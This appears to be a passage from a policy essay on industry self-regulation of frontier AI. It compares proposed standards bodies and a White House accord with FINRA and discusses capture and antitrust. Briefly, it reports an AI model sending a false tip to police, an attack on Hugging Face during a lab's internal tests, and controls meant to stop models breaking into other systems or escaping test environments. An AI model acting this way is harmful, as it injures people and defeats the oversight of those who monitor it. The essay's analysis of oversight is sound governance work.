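A reviewer can make the excuse harder to use by asking the lab which competitor it expects to go ahead, when, and on what evidence, and then comparing that forecast with what happened. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct, and OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. Both are steps in this direction, but neither company has published a forecast of this kind that outsiders could later check.

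## Review shared between rivals: the plan for a standards body

If every rival lab accepts the same review, none of them falls behind by accepting it, just as a penalty on both labs in the invented example kept both careful. Shared review therefore has to cover every serious competitor. Someone also has to be able to detect cheating, and a company has to lose more by cheating than it gains.

### Joint promises before 2026

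Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop and share good practice. Academics and campaigning groups also joined, but the companies were free to ignore the partnership's recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

The White House asked for more in July 2023. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered it notable that the promises explicitly targeted frontier models. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, the companies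 intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises arguably still apply. No official was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. Academics later checked using public evidence and gave the companies an average score of little more than half.

Within days of the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists among its aims safety research, best practices for building and releasing models, and sharing information with lawmakers and academics. The forum gave the companies a place to compare methods, but it did not inspect them.

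At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model exceeded it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, and the other signers had no say in the decision.

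### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more authority. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models and design the tests for them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* adds that the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that concern national security. It would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their systems secure and fund safety research. Hassabis also allowed for the body to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became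 serious enough.

Fortune (2026) described the voluntary stage of review as starting at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis's phrase was "up to 30 days". That sets a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over a model the day before launch. Review could become compulsory once the tests had proved effective.

Axios found that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also favoured bodies that could set standards, certify that labs met them, and limit access to systems the bodies judged too dangerous.

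### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their records, and sets exams that brokers must pass before they can work. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally cannot trade securities with the public.

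The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, so the firms that pay for FINRA can't rewrite them on their own. Nor can the firms leave FINRA and stay in business. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

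### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body when Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

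The three companies therefore planned to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without the government. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This last task could be the most useful, because a company can hardly break a promise as vague as "protect model weights". If the authority specified which defences a lab must have, an auditor could check whether any were missing.

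The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought the center had too few resources for the job. 李 reports that the two bodies had not agreed how to divide the work.

A second government review makes the division harder. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies take part voluntarily and that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. If the authority doesn't know what the government tests, it may repeat some tests and skip others, assuming the government has done them. The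 administration had also reportedly told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments. The authority could then become the main source of public test results, if it chose to publish any.

By early December the three companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any enforcement powers.

### The Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September, after Trump met technology executives at the White House. The accord's four layers are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

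Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that under the accord companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and the staff who oversee this must have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to assess each company, and an independent committee of its board is to review internal reports on how the controls are working. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

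The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
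- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since by February outsiders should be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and the date of the meeting. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety, so the meeting may change little for them.

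Each company also hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if labs had to use accredited firms. Publicly traded companies also pay their own financial auditors, and in 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect those auditors. The labs' standards authority could do part of that job by certifying AI auditors. But it will probably not exist by 31 December, so the labs may later ask it to approve firms they are already paying.

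The task force has sometimes sounded stricter than the accord. Axios reported that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the task force told labs that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". Labs had reason to take this seriously even without a formal penalty, because that summer, according to De Mooy, the government had used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Fear of the government may make companies comply, but it is a poor substitute for published rules because companies cannot tell in advance what will get them into trouble.

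### What the AI plans have in common with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | No law requires it; membership rules undecided | Six companies signed voluntarily |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and certified auditors; its own testing undecided | An auditor that each company hires |
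| Fines | Yes | None announced | None |
| Expulsion | Yes, which generally ends a firm's business with the public | None announced | None |
| Government regulator above it | The SEC | None | A White House task force, with no announced means of enforcement |

The authority would resemble FINRA mainly in who pays for it and who writes the rules. FINRA's other powers depend on compulsory membership, which the authority would lack. A lab that quit or was expelled could keep selling its models.

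Congress could change that, but Trump opposes new legislation, and De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot create a licensing system unless an existing law allows it. Customers such as banks, hospitals and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by insisting on certified models, since expulsion would then cost a lab real money. They might do so after an accident that hurt them, but a bank has little reason to reject the best model because its maker failed to report an incident that affected somebody else.

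### Capture by the members

Members who finance a regulator and choose its leaders may weaken its rules or turn them against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and "the dispute is over who writes them". Gomez competes with these labs, but developers of open models also worry about being shut out of the rule-making. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised self-regulation by AI companies.

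Incumbents have misused safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving a plastic alternative. The plastic conduit lost the vote, and the Supreme Court later ruled that one of its makers could sue.

The labs can reply that the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work at the labs or with them, and that testing needs a great deal of computing power. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry. Rivals also have a reason to police one another, since a lab that obeys a burdensome rule will want its competitors caught if they break it. But this incentive helps only with enforcement, because when the members write the rules, they all benefit from making them easy to follow.

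FINRA limits this problem by requiring that governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. The labs have not said whether their body would do the same. Some candidates on the working group's list, not all of whom it had contacted, are well qualified but have conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, is on OpenAI's safety committee. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, so she could end up advising on the qualifications that METR must meet as an auditor. Barring such people would leave very few who understand the subject, so the authority would more likely need rules on when they must recuse themselves.

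### Antitrust law

American law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. An agreement to report accidents carries little legal risk, and courts usually accept joint safety standards that a standards body has set through a fair process. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier, because customers would have fewer products to choose from and the labs could charge more for the old ones.

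A good motive may not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheaply built, dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a profession could not overrule it by arguing that competition was unsafe. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

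Government oversight would help protect the labs from antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers could not be sued under antitrust law for fixing their commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. The three labs plan a body with no government regulator above it, which gives up a possible source of legal protection as well as a source of discipline. The White House's encouragement offers much less protection, because it does not bind the next administration and a competitor such as Cohere could still bring its own case.

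### Labs that stay out, and foreign rivals

The authority's first round of reviews would not cover Meta or many developers of open models, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This is reasonable while they are well behind, since a careful lab loses little to a competitor that cannot match its product. It becomes a serious gap if one of them catches up, because a member's 30-day wait for review would give that developer a head start. The Joint Commitment includes Meta, but it calls for audits and internal controls and does not require anyone to wait.

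Foreign labs present a similar problem, and an American body can do less about it. Hassabis's compulsory stage would apply to any model distributed in the United States, so a Chinese company would have to pass the tests to sell there. It could still train any model at home, and Americans could download an open model from a foreign website. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but their call gives nobody the right to inspect a Chinese lab.

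Foreign competition is an argument against only some kinds of shared review. A long joint slowdown would let foreign labs catch up, but reporting incidents takes members very little time, and stronger protection against theft would help them stay ahead. The authority could therefore begin with rules on security and reporting, even if China never joined, and leave slowdowns to governments.

### Models that never leave the lab

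A 30-day check before launch would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests. A lab might also keep its best model private and use it for research on the next one. If a rule applied only to released models, a lab could avoid review by keeping a system internal, and it would have more reason to do so the more dangerous the system seemed.

Such gaps have hampered FINRA too. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud. He ran it through an investment advisory business, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers.

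The Joint Commitment does better on this point than Hassabis's proposal, because its controls cover what models can do and whether they break into other systems, as well as what a company sells. The authority's planned rules on incidents could also cover internal accidents. But incident reports come after the damage and depend on the lab noticing the incident, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case. To find such problems earlier, auditors would need to visit during training and see the lab's monitoring records, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic.

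### Ethical questions that a safety test leaves out

The authority would concentrate on testing and audits rather than general ethical guidelines, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still help a government watch its citizens, or keep lonely people talking for hours a day. The accord signed at the White House is also mainly about whether companies can control their models, and much less about whom those models should serve.

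A narrow remit has advantages. Companies that disagree about war or erotica can agree that a model should not break out of its test environment, and an auditor can check whether it did. Many people would also rather have elected governments than a group of AI companies settle the moral questions. Each lab could keep its own ethics board for questions outside the remit.

But a lab's own board faces the competitive pressure that shared review is supposed to remove. If all the labs had shared a rule on surveillance, the Pentagon could not have turned so easily from Anthropic to OpenAI. A joint refusal to sell might count as an illegal boycott, though, and the government could respond as it did to Anthropic. A shared rule would also give a few companies together far more power over military policy than any one has alone, which strengthens the democratic objection to such limits.

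Emotional dependence would be easier to include because researchers can measure some of it. The authority could require every lab to study its heaviest users before launching a feature that encourages attachment, and give the results to an auditor. Under such a rule, OpenAI's well-being council could have asked whether adult mode met a standard that also applied to Google and Anthropic.
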